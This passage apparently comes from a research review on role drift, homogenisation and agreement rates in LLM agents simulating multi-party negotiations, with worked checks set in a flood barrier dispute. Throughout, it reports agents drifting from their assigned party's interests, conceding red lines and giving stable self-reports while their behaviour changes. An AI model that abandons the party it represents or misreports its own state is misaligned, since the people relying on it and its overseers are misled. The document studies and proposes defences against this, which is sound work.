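In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) paired two copies of a chatbot and gave each a simple instruction, such as always replying in French. For each round, they asked one copy a test question outside the conversation, and a short program scored the answer, for example by detecting its language. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its own instruction within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen.

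Newer models drift too, which matters because that model is long out of date and speaking French is not much of an interest to defend. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The models drifted out of character faster when the user kept setting tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, than when the user interviewed the characters about themselves. Over time, each model's answers became more like the ones it gave without a character. A negotiation probably resembles the tasks more than the interviews.

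Asking an agent who it is may not reveal that it is losing its role. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play people with different levels of ADHD and chat with a neutral partner for 18 turns. The models' scores on a symptom questionnaire about themselves hardly changed, but when other models rated the conversations, the ratings for the strongest personas fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between turns 6 and 18. The decline nearly disappeared in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) when the conversation followed a script of questions relevant to the persona. An agenda with regular questions to each party about its own concerns might likewise help a stakeholder agent stay in role.

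The best evidence from bargaining comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues, who ran more than 2,500 conversations about cars, hotel rooms, supplies and, for comparison, medical check-ups. They used a model to flag agents that had taken on their partner's role. Across the three kinds of sale, the rate was lowest for GPT-5, at 2–10%, and highest for Gemini-2.5-Flash, at 64–73%. GPT-4o switched roles in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Models with extended reasoning switched only slightly less often than those without (32.8% against 37.7%).

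Drift began on average around the eighth turn. In the Bt trial, three agents shared 12 turns, so each spoke only about four times and may have stopped before this kind of drift usually starts. Customers drifted more often than sellers. The researchers think this may be because training text emphasises business roles. If so, agents representing consumers or residents might start to sound like the authority they are bargaining with.

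Shekkizhar and colleagues also report that 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal despite the drift. They looked for drift only in completed conversations, so they can't show whether it makes completion less likely. The judge counted borrowed language, perspective and objectives all as drift, and they don't compare the terms that drifting and steady customers obtained in the main text. An organiser therefore can't tell from these rates how often a customer's agent gave away something it should have kept.

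### Why the role fades

One proposed cause is that the brief has less influence on the model's output as the transcript grows. When a language model produces a token, a mechanism called *attention* determines how much each earlier token contributes. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on later messages leaves less for the brief. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token brief would receive 50% of the weight in a 1,000-token transcript and 5% in a 10,000-token one.

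Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that one component of a small Llama model gave to the brief. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns, which suggests that other speakers' text causes much of the decline. In a six-party negotiation, an agent reads about five messages for each one it writes, so attention to its brief might decline sooner than in a two-party conversation. However, the measurements show only that attention and obedience decline together, not that one causes the other. A model that can read longer texts won't necessarily avoid the problem, since every conversation in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study fitted well within the model's limit.

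The idea that attention fades steadily also fits poorly with *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 real sessions in which people used AI coding assistants. Drift from the assistant's usual manner was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Passages from unrelated sessions produced a similar shift. The kind of conversation may therefore matter as well as its length.

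A second explanation is that the model returns to the polite assistant it became in post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles and recorded their *activations*, the internal numbers from which a model calculates its next token. They then calculated a direction in this space of numbers:

Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average for all the roles

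The further a role lies in this direction, the more it resembles the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers tend to be close to the assistant, while hermits and ghosts are far from it. For two of the models, the zealot was among the roles least like the assistant. Qwen's assistant closely resembled a facilitator, a collaborator and a moderator. If a campaigner's agent returned to that default, it might start mediating a dispute when it was supposed to take a side. A regulator's agent would change less because its role is closer to the default.

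Applying this to negotiation is a guess, because Lu and colleagues mainly studied assistants that drift away from their default character, for example when talking to emotionally vulnerable users. They could prevent this drift by keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis. The same technique would work poorly for an agent playing a campaigner, because it keeps the model close to the default assistant.

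Agents also imitate each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one for and one against a statement. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation usually ended in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic, which Ko and Geiping call an *attractor*. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each debated its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual ending, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way.

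The models' positions didn't always change along with their style. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended towards neutrality, and GPT sometimes became more supportive of a statement it was supposed to oppose. Grok kept its position even when its messages came to resemble the other side's. An organiser who uses different models for different parties should therefore swap which model plays which party between runs. Otherwise a settlement might favour the authority only because its model was less easily influenced.

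### When the software loses the brief

When a model seems to lose its role, an organiser should first check that it is still receiving its brief. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal assistant called Paul that suddenly referred to Paul as somebody else. The software included Paul's description in the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history was intact, so the omission wasn't visible from outside.

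In the reconstruction, automated status checks preceded a message from the user. The agent failed to respond properly as Paul in 37 of 40 sessions without the description, and in none of the 20 sessions that included it on every turn. More status checks did not make failure more likely. The agent could stay in the role for a while without the description if the conversation contained many details about Paul. It returned to the role in every session where Fraile Navarro tried restoring the description.

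Some agents seemed to recover on their own when the user objected. But when asked who was speaking, only one of 18 still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 in the group that had kept the description. Fraile Navarro calls this *latent identity reversion*. The same fault could easily occur in a stakeholder simulation that pauses overnight, and readers of the transcript might never notice. Researchers can easily rule it out by storing the complete prompt for every turn and checking that each one contains the brief.

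### Asking the same question twice

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, developed Li's method into a measure that works for any open question. They ask an agent about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation, and repeat the questions at intervals. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift at turn *t* is

drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the first answer and the answer at turn *t*

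Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose the question to the farmers' agent in the flood barrier dispute is "What worries you most?" Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more without such neat meanings, but imagine one with three, for land, money and the marsh. Before the talks, the agent answers that the farmers will lose fields and need money to replace them, which gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). At turn 12 it mentions the same worries with more emphasis on money, giving (0.6, 0.8, 0). Each list has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products:

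0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

The drift is only 0.04. If the agent had talked about money for the marsh instead, giving the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), the similarity would have been 0.36 and the drift 0.64.

The low figure suggests that the agent still sounds like a worried farmer, but on the same turn it could vote for a medium barrier with small compensation, which crosses the farmers' red line. The question was about worries, so the agent could have given the same answer whatever it had just agreed to. A question about the red line itself would be better, but it could still miss the change, because "We will never accept small compensation" and "We will now accept small compensation" differ by one word and may have similar embeddings.

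The organiser should ask each question several times before the talks, to see how much the answers vary without any negotiation. During the talks, the organiser should put the questions to a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, as in Ding and colleagues' study. Asking a farmers' agent about its fields every few turns in the negotiation itself would remind it of its role and so change the behaviour being measured.

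### Rescoring the options

A matching check on interests would ask the copied agent to score the options again and compare the result with the brief. For the farmers, it might look like this:

| | A1 low | A2 medium | A3 high | B1 small | B2 medium | B3 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 40 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 60 |
| Turn 12 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 35 | 45 | 60 |

The average change is only 7.5 points per option, and the agent's order of preference has not changed. But a medium barrier with small compensation has risen from 25 points to 60, and a low barrier with small compensation from 40 to 75. Both now pass the threshold of 55, so the agent would accept two deals that its party would refuse. Counting the deals that have become acceptable is therefore more useful than averaging the changes.

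The check also helps distinguish drift from an ordinary concession. An agent that offers medium compensation but still scores large compensation at 60 points has only made a concession. If it now scores small compensation at 35 points, its preferences have changed. The change is sometimes justified, for instance if the town has shown that small compensation would cover the farmers' losses, so somebody should read the messages before calling it drift.

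This proposal still needs testing. If the brief contains the scores, the agent can repeat them without acting on them, just as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' models kept answering correctly about themselves while their behaviour faded. The organiser should therefore also offer the copied agent a few complete deals to accept or refuse, and use the brief to score every offer the agent makes in the real negotiation, starting with the first turn. Cosentino and colleagues' agents often made concessions without gaining anything on their own priorities, and if an agent does this from the start, measuring only how its behaviour changes later could miss the problem.

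When a brief has no scores, a second model can check the agent's reasons. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, assigned small models values such as security or simplicity and had them rank policies after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each model based its reasoning on its assigned value, without seeing its ranking or the debate. Two models with the same instruction to put security first scored about 0.97 and 0.59 on child welfare policy, and the lower-scoring one often based its arguments on performance instead. Sela notes that such a judge may give high ratings for using the right vocabulary. For example, an agent representing farmers could score well by mentioning farms often while accepting a bad deal.

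### When and how to remind an agent

The obvious remedy is to repeat the brief. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The models played students with ADHD who were telling a friend about their school day. Without reminders, ratings of their symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale.

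After the first eight turns, repeating the whole description slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22–27%. Intervening only once the ratings had fallen by a set amount worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The most effective method used a separate model that compared recent behaviour with the original and wrote a specific correction. It slowed the decline by 87%, though the ratings still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, largely because some of the loss came before the first correction.

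The 87% figure probably overstates how well this method works, because the correcting model received the judges' ratings of each symptom, and the researchers measured success with the same judges' ratings on the same scale. The principle is still good for negotiations. If a farmers' agent offers to accept small compensation, "your party cannot accept this, because it would not cover the lost fields" should help more than "remember that you represent the farmers". The organiser has to take such corrections from the brief, or they will become a way of steering the outcome.

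The benefit of a reminder was also brief. When Leins and colleagues repeated the description on a fixed schedule, ratings rose slightly with each reminder and then fell again. It therefore seems sensible to repeat the red lines before every offer and vote, from the start of the talks. Leins and colleagues showed the reminder only to the agent concerned and only for its next reply. This may matter, since Shekkizhar and colleagues found that refreshing the agents' identities every few turns made their conversations disordered.

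A more successful method required each reply to include a short statement of the agent's role, which the software removed before passing on the message. Drift fell to about 9% with GPT and Claude models. The test left out the Gemini models, including the one that drifted most, so the 9% is not comparable with the highest rates in the study. Stating a role also doesn't guarantee that the agent will defend it.

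Ding and colleagues tested whether a single exchange of about 78 tokens could restore a model's usual assistant manner. They first gave 23 models part of one long coding session and asked them personal questions, such as which programming language they liked best. Seventeen moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual manner on a scale from 0 to 3. After the short exchange, nearly all of them scored close to the maximum. But the exchange described the models as AI assistants without aesthetic preferences, which almost dictates the answer to a question about a favourite language. On new tests of whether models kept to a required format, it worked no better than an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the assistant's character. A stakeholder agent would also need a different text, one reminding it that it speaks for the farmers.

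A more promising repair is to change how the software presents the conversation to each agent. Luo and Laban suspected that agents confuse their roles partly because the usual labels, "user" and "assistant", don't make clear who said what when both speakers are models. Their software stores each message under the speaker's real name and rewrites the history for each agent, labelling its own messages "self" and the other's "partner". In simulated conversations between advice seekers and advisers, human annotators found role confusion in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary history, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the rewritten history. A judging model still flagged role confusion in 3% to 24% of the conversations with the rewritten history.

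The effect on the agents' stated motivations was smaller. Rewriting the history clearly reduced drift in GPT-4o-mini's answers about its motivation, but it had very little effect on Qwen's answers and no reliable effect on DeepSeek's. A negotiation with several parties would need a separate label for each party, which Luo and Laban describe but did not test. Rewriting the history takes almost no effort, so an organiser might as well do it.

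*Digital Pantheon* (2026) comes closest to reminding agents of their interests. It simulates coalition talks between political parties, and on every turn the software searches a party's policy documents for up to five passages related to the conversation and adds them to the prompt as strict limits. These limits are meant to stop agents from conceding core promises, but a model can still fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. The search could also miss a red line that nobody has mentioned recently, which is when an agent might stop following it. It would be safer to include every red line on every turn and search only for the supporting arguments. The prompt can also include structured notes about past offers.

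### Which results come from negotiations

Most of this evidence comes from conversations in which nobody had anything to bargain over:

| Study | Situation | What could drift | Negotiation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two chatbots talking | Obedience to simple instructions | No |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Fictional characters answering a user | Tone, knowledge and identity | No |
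| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Conversations with a neutral partner | Self-description and behaviour | No |
| Leins and colleagues | A student talking to a friend | Behaviour | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Coding sessions | Tone and stated preferences | No |
| Fraile Navarro | A personal assistant | Identity | No |
| Luo and Laban | Advice and support | Concerns, emotions, motivation and role | No |
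| Ko and Geiping | Debates between two models | Style and position | No |
| Sela | Ranking policies after a debate | Values behind the reasoning | No |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Sales between two agents | Language, perspective and objectives together | Yes, two parties |

The remedies may well work in negotiation too, since a negotiating agent runs on the same kinds of model and also depends on its prompt. The rates are much less likely to apply, because the other parties keep challenging an agent's interests, which could either weaken its commitment to them or remind it of them. An organiser could test this by extending a scored game to 30 or 40 turns, rescoring the options every five turns, and repeating the red lines before each offer in half the runs. If the farmers' agents still refuse small compensation at the end of both sets of runs, a change in their tone is probably harmless.

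## When positions and endings become uniform

An agent that keeps its role to the last turn can still mislead the organiser, for instance if simulated farmers never disagree about questions that divide real ones. This loss of differences that exist in the real dispute is called *homogenisation*. The parties may converge on one view, as when even the forestry company came to oppose the Longaví reservoir. A varied group may be reduced to a stereotype, so that a hundred simulated growers give much the same answer. The runs may also all end the same way, however much the conversations differed.

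Uniformity is a warning sign when nothing in the dispute explains it. But in the flood barrier game with every threshold at 55, only one deal is feasible, so competent agents should reach it every time.

### A group reduced to its stereotype

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models with 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The models, which date from 2023, gave 100 answers per group to each question. These answers varied less than the members' own by nearly every measure. GPT-4's 100 answers tended to cover only three points of a five-point scale.

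For some groups, the models' answers also resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. Speaking as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 linked its view of immigration to being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because text that names an identity often comes from people who don't share it. An agent told only "you are a farmer" might similarly repeat what non-farmers write about farmers.

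Newer models have a related problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the age, education, politics and other details of real survey respondents and asked how each person had answered. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5% among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers. More capable models were no better.

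Chen and colleagues call this the opposite of flattening, because the models exaggerate the differences between groups. But the two findings fit together, as the formula for their measure shows:

share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Suppose small growers rate a labelling rule at 40 out of 100 on average and an equal number of large growers rate it at 60, with a standard deviation of 30 points in each group. Each group's average is 10 points from the overall average, so the variation between groups is 10² = 100. The variation within them is 30² = 900, so farm size explains 10% of the total. If the standard deviation falls to 10 and the averages stay the same, farm size explains 100/200, or 50%. A model that makes the members of each group too similar will therefore make membership look too important. The models in the study probably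 did both, since they also inflated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four.

Chen and colleagues used the models to pick the group with the most extreme view on a question, and got the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. An agency that used the models to decide whom to consult about labelling could easily invite the large growers to a meeting when the small ones were the most opposed.

Stereotypes may also remove possible trades. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that simulated Americans' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Negotiators often find a deal because somebody has an unexpected combination of interests, such as a farmer who wants compensation but also fishes in the marsh. A stereotypical farmer is less likely to have such a combination.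 Where farmers are known to disagree, an organiser could write two or three briefs from interviews with different farmers and use each in some of the runs.

### Why training narrows the answers

Post-training probably causes part of the problem. Training on people's preferences usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this procedure greatly over-represents the majority when people disagree. Suppose a share *p* of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model originally gave both equally often. If the training works perfectly, the odds that it gives A become

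(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If 60% of people prefer A and *β* is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. A 60–40 split among people has become near-unanimity.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) proposes another explanation. A post-trained model may be simulating an assistant who plays a farmer. The same assistant would then play every farmer, making them more alike. The study found that post-training made models better at estimating how a group's opinions divide but made their answers less varied when they played its members. The paper also allows for a simpler explanation, that training makes all output less varied and no assistant character is involved.

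Post-training makes models worse at predicting people's choices, as well as less varied. Binz and colleagues found that models guessed people's most common choices less often after post-training, which a loss of variety alone would not explain.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that raising a model's temperature can't restore the variety lost in training. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, it began to write nonsense before its opinions became as varied as people's.

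Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested several remedies on seven models with 100 open questions. A one-sentence brief giving an occupation increased the variety of opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of the low-effort methods, which included raising the temperature and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives. Adding age, race and location to the occupation did not consistently help, and it reduced variety with some models. Using more characters worked better than describing each one in more detail. The measure counts how many different views appear, not how common those views are among real people, so it is more useful to an organiser looking for issues than to one estimating support.

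More varied answers can also be less realistic. Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, diversity instructions and life stories weakened the excessive correlations between opinions mainly by making answers more random. When they repeated the questions in a test of stability over ten days, Qwen's characters were only 33–59% as consistent as people. A farmer who opposes labelling should usually still oppose it a week later.

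### Parties that converge on one view

Discussion can remove differences that the briefs created. In Yao's experiment, detailed characters raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when each answered alone, and by 82% when each answered follow-up questions in an interview. In group discussions between five agents, the gain was only 15%. The conditions used different numbers of characters, which may explain some of the gap. Nobody had told the agents to agree, and instructions to look for disagreement didn't spread their opinions any further.

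Positions tend to become more uniform in longer discussions. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama agents held 362 debates under a neutral moderator and usually ended with similar positions, more so after seven rounds than after three. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that agents also dropped facts as their positions converged. In a Bt negotiation, the parties might agree on a residue limit after everyone had stopped mentioning how slowly the spores disappear in greenhouses. An organiser can check for dropped facts by comparing the last few messages with the evidence the agents received at the start.

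One cause of this uniformity is that the agents often share a model and therefore its preferences. According to *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), bias in individual agents and a tendency to conform can together lock a group into one answer if their replies contain little randomness. Mixing different agents made this less likely.

Sela tested mixing models on two policy questions, how to protect children in troubled families and how to make housing affordable. Three agents debated three options, and seven evaluators with assigned values then ranked the options without seeing each other's rankings. In 25 runs per question, every agent was a copy of Mistral-7B. In another 35, the evaluators used seven different models.

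The article's concentration index fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing when the seven evaluators did not share a model. This means the average number of evaluators who backed the most popular option fell from 5.6 to 4.5 for child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 for housing.

Intensive family support won all 25 child welfare runs with the shared model and 32 of 35 with the mixture. It offered families more help than the other options, so the agreement may have been reasonable. The housing result is more worrying because the winner depended on the models used. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs with the shared model but only 12 of 35 with the mixture, where rent control won 15, deregulation won three and five were tied. The evaluators had the same values in both versions. Anyone who had run only the shared-model version would have reported broad support for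 public housing, when much of that support came from Mistral-7B.

Mixing models increases disagreement but doesn't guarantee the right disagreement. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of replacing Mistral-7B, because Sela did not run seven copies of each of the other models.

Newer models may still have this problem. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6-sol followed the majority more strictly and was less stubborn. The study warns that models may be poor substitutes for people because groups of models reach different outcomes than groups of people do.

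### Three disputes that almost never ended in agreement

Despite this convergence, Andric (2026) found in *Diversity Without Fidelity* that simulated parties almost never signed deals without the right kind of notes. The study simulates negotiated rulemaking, an American procedure in which an agency invites the affected parties to negotiate a rule before adopting it.

In the first dispute, a capital markets authority, two banks, a trade association and a public interest group negotiate limits on banks' trading for their own profit. The second is the same, except that the industry presents a united front. In the third, a grid authority and four groups of electricity users and suppliers negotiate over whose power to cut first in an emergency.

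A run has at most 15 turns, so each of the five agents speaks about three times. On its turn, an agent chooses to support, oppose, concede, counter or leave, and gives a short reason. A fixed rule then classifies the ending from the last ten turns:

- **Consensus:** at least 80% of the moves are support or concessions, including every move in the latest full round.
- **Compromise:** at least 30% of the moves are concessions, and they come from two or more parties.
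- **Authority decision:** neither of these happens, so the talks end without agreement and the authority decides.

The talks count as broken down if anyone leaves in those turns, but this never happened. The rule is based only on the agents' moves. It doesn't check that the parties to a compromise accepted the same text, which a real rule would require.

Andric used four models and ran each dispute 15 times in each of three versions. In the first, agents had only the brief and the last five turns. The second switched on the model's reasoning mode. The third gave each agent a private notebook, which it rewrote before every move. The notebook had five fields: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. The table shows how many of each model's 45 runs ended in agreement.

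| Model | No notebook | Reasoning, no notebook | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | no reasoning mode | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement. With it, 141 of 180 reached one, and 136 of those were compromises.

Reasoning changed how the talks looked in these runs, but none of the endings. In the electricity dispute, DeepSeek's agents with reasoning softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. The agents built partial coalitions and traded exceptions. Andric read the final turns and found that every run still had a party rejecting a core demand, most often the electricity distributors' demand to recover their costs. GPT-5.2's agents with reasoning, by contrast, chose "counter" on every turn of all 45 runs.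 Both models produced the same result every time, though a reader of the transcripts would probably have trusted DeepSeek much more.

### What the controls rule out

The notebook could have worked for several uninteresting reasons, such as giving the agents more room to write. Andric tested many of them, mostly with Gemini:

| Change | Runs | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Longer output, no notebook | 90 | 0 |
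| Notebooks about other things, such as the process or the form of messages | 60 | 0 |
| Free private thinking before each move | 15 | 0 |
| Ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained | 15 | 0 |
| Temperature of 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, no notebook, with or without reasoning | 60 | 0 |
| The same temperatures, with the notebook | 30 | 30 |
| Notebook without the vocabulary of concessions | 10 | 10 |

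These results are good evidence that longer output, randomness and private thinking are not enough, and that the notes have to be about the negotiation. DeepSeek with reasoning departed from its usual ending in two of 45 extra runs with a larger output limit, reaching agreement both times. In the first dispute, it reached agreement in 12 of 15 runs when it had both reasoning and the notebook.

Andric also concludes, on weaker evidence, that an agent must write the notes itself, because the ready-made summary failed. The summary left out the open issues and the assessment of opponents, which may be the most useful fields. The agents who received it countered on all 225 turns, so the summary can only have shown them that nobody had softened. A fairer test would give agents the notes from a run that ended in compromise.

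Andric's hand-written programs, which showed that the rules allowed agreement, played the first dispute. The most successful became more likely to concede as the deadline approached. Its probability of conceding on turn *t* of 15 was

(*t* / 15)^*b*

with *b* drawn between 0.5 and 3 for each party. At *b* = 2, a party concedes with a probability of 11% on turn 5 and 64% on turn 12. Groups of these programs agreed in 14 of 15 runs. A version with some random moves managed 13, as did a mixture of strategies, while parties that waited to see enough softening from the others managed seven. Parties that never conceded reached no agreements, and neither did parties that mostly waited for somebody else to concede first. DeepSeek's agents with reasoning resembled the last group, since they softened but never closed.

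Technical faults could have produced the same endings. When the software can't read a move, it records "oppose", which pushes the talks towards failure. The first batch of GPT-5.2 runs in the electricity dispute consisted entirely of connection errors, and this rule would have classified every run as a failure to agree. Andric discarded the batch and ran it again. In the remaining main runs with reasoning, changing every faulty move to a concession would have turned at most three of the 15 endings in any dispute into agreements. An organiser who sees only deadlock should first check that the agents were responding.

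### Was it sensible to hold out?

Perhaps the agents were right not to agree. The authority would decide any open issue after the last turn, so the parties lost nothing by refusing to settle. Every prompt also included the statement that the authority would decide "based on positions taken". A party that expects a ruling somewhere between the final positions has good reason to end with a demanding position. The authority was itself one of the five parties and had even less reason to compromise.

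Andric's first reply is that the simple programs reached agreement under the same rules. But they were coded to concede, and without scores nobody can say whether conceding benefited them. Andric's second reply is that agents who had decided to wait for a ruling would probably not have explored and softened as DeepSeek's did. That is possible, but a party waiting for a ruling might also do this to look reasonable.

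The third reply is the most convincing. The notebook runs had the same authority and deadline, and most ended in agreement. If the agents had worked out that waiting was better, keeping notes should not have changed their decisions so often. The objection may explain why agreement was rare, but not why it depended so heavily on a notebook.

Evidence from real negotiations also suggests that neither version is realistic. Studies that Andric cites found full consensus in about a third of real negotiated rulemakings, where an agency also stood ready to decide. The simulations without notes reached agreement far less often, and those with notes far more often, although the fixed rule's "compromise" is a looser standard than full consensus. Andric accepts that the version with notes is also implausible and uses it only to show that agreement was possible. A useful next experiment would penalize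 waiting, for example by announcing that the authority's ruling will be worse for every party than a compromise.

The study has other limits. Fifteen identical endings are still consistent with a true agreement rate of up to about 20%, though pooling the 135 runs with reasoning lowers that upper limit to about 3%. All three disputes used the same five kinds of party, moves and rule for endings, and most of the controls used one lightweight model. No people negotiated the same disputes, so the study can show that universal deadlock is implausible but not what the right rate of deadlock would be.

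### Why some set-ups agree to almost anything and others to nothing

The same model can show either fault, over-agreement or deadlock, depending on a few choices by the organiser.

| Set-up | What the agents are told | What counts as agreement | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports-zone game, Abdelnabi's team | Be very open to compromise | The company's last proposal suits five of six parties | 81% |
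| TASMAN, Sarker and colleagues | Accept nothing below the threshold; some parties should hold out for more | The first proposal with four of five votes | 41.5–99.5%, depending on the model |
| Rulemaking, *Diversity Without Fidelity* | Pursue ranked aims within red lines | Enough concessions or support in the last ten turns | 0.3% without the notebook, 78% with it |

The first factor is the wording of the agents' brief. The sports-zone agents had a threshold for accepting an offer, but the rulemaking agents had none. As Andric points out, making another counterproposal is defensible on any single turn, but an agent that does so every turn never closes a deal.

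Memory is the second influence. A rulemaking agent that could see only five turns and had no notes could easily lose track of how far the others had moved. The notebook recorded these moves and drew attention to concessions, which may be why it produced compromise so reliably. An organiser who adds a notebook for convenience could turn a deadlocked simulation into one that ends in agreement without changing the parties' aims.

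The same conversation can end differently depending on the closing rule. Suppose the town finishes the barrier talks by proposing a medium barrier with medium compensation. The conservationists support it, and the farmers say they could live with it but would like a review after five years. With thresholds of 55, the sports-zone rule would record an agreement, because the software checks only the scores. Under TASMAN's rule, the farmers would have to vote. The rulemaking rule would probably record no agreement if the farmers had labelled their reply a counterproposal, because it doesn't count even a polite counterproposal as a concession.

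The time limit helps determine whether a negotiation ends in agreement. In the main set of TASMAN games, Gemini's successful negotiations took an average of 12.7 of the 15 permitted rounds when the agents had no trust scores. With a ten-round limit, most of those negotiations would have failed unless the agents had conceded sooner.

How agents learn about a deadline can matter as much as its length. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had LLM agents play a manager and a job candidate negotiating a contract within four to six minutes. The software subtracted the time it would take to speak each message aloud. GPT-5.1 agents closed 12 of 300 deals when told the limit only at the start, and 97 when also shown the remaining time on every turn, although their offers were worth about the same. With a limit on turns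 instead of minutes, they closed 99% of deals.

Replacing the countdown with a plain reminder to act urgently worked even better than showing the time. The effect of showing the time varied between models. It raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%, but the smaller Qwen3-8B without reasoning stayed at about 31% either way. With reasoning switched on, Qwen spent so long thinking that it ran out of time and closed almost no deals. Sehgal and colleagues had no human comparison, so the right rate is unknown here too. But anyone who ran only the first version would have reported that the manager and the candidate were nearly irreconcilable, when the main problem was that the agents couldn't tell how much time was left.

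### Reading a single result

An agreement rate therefore depends on the whole set-up, and the parties' interests are only one part of it. With the same briefs, an agency could have concluded from the rulemaking simulation that the banks would never compromise or that they nearly always would, though neither result would have shown how banks behave. Before treating a rate near 0% or 100% as evidence about the dispute, an organiser should change the notes, the wording and the closing rule one at a time and check whether the rate stays about the same.

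Lively transcripts can't replace a count of how the runs ended, as DeepSeek's varied failures show. Varied endings don't prove that the simulation is realistic either, because the mixture of models in Sela's housing runs changed who won while the values stayed the same.

Uniform endings also hide differences between disputes. Without the notebook, GPT-5.2 reached no agreement in any of the three rulemaking cases, so uniting the industry appeared to make no difference. With the notebook, it reached agreement in five of 15 runs when the industry was divided, seven when it was united, and 13 in the electricity dispute. The gap between five and seven could be chance, but the electricity dispute was clearly easier to settle, and the runs without the notebook did not show this. Someone testing whether a veto helps consumers could likewise find no effect because nothing passes, or because everything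 does. The comparison is only worth making in a set-up where some runs reach agreement and others do not.

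## Testing a simulation before relying on it

An organiser can detect most of these faults before anyone acts on the results. The checks that need no language model are best done first, because they take minutes and may show that the more expensive ones are not worth running. The organiser should also write down what would count as failure before seeing any results, because almost any outcome looks reasonable once somebody has explained it.

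### Checks without a language model

The first test is to list every feasible deal with a short program. If the list is empty, any agreement in the simulation is an error. The set-up fails if somebody who knows the dispute can name a deal that everyone would sign but that isn't on the list. It also fails if a guess determines whether any deal is feasible.

Suppose all three parties in the flood barrier dispute must consent and have the same threshold. Three deals are feasible at a threshold of 40 points, one at 41 to 60, and none at 61 or above. An organiser who doesn't know whether the real thresholds are closer to 55 or 65 can't tell whether agreement is possible, even after running the simulation a thousand times.

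The second test runs scripted negotiators through the same software, as *Diversity Without Fidelity* did. Programs that concede as the deadline approaches should usually reach agreement, and programs that never concede should not. If the conceding programs also fail to agree, the rules or the way the software classifies endings probably prevent agreement. If the programs that never concede reach agreement, the software is recording deals that didn't happen. This test is more important when there are no scores, because there is then no list of feasible deals.

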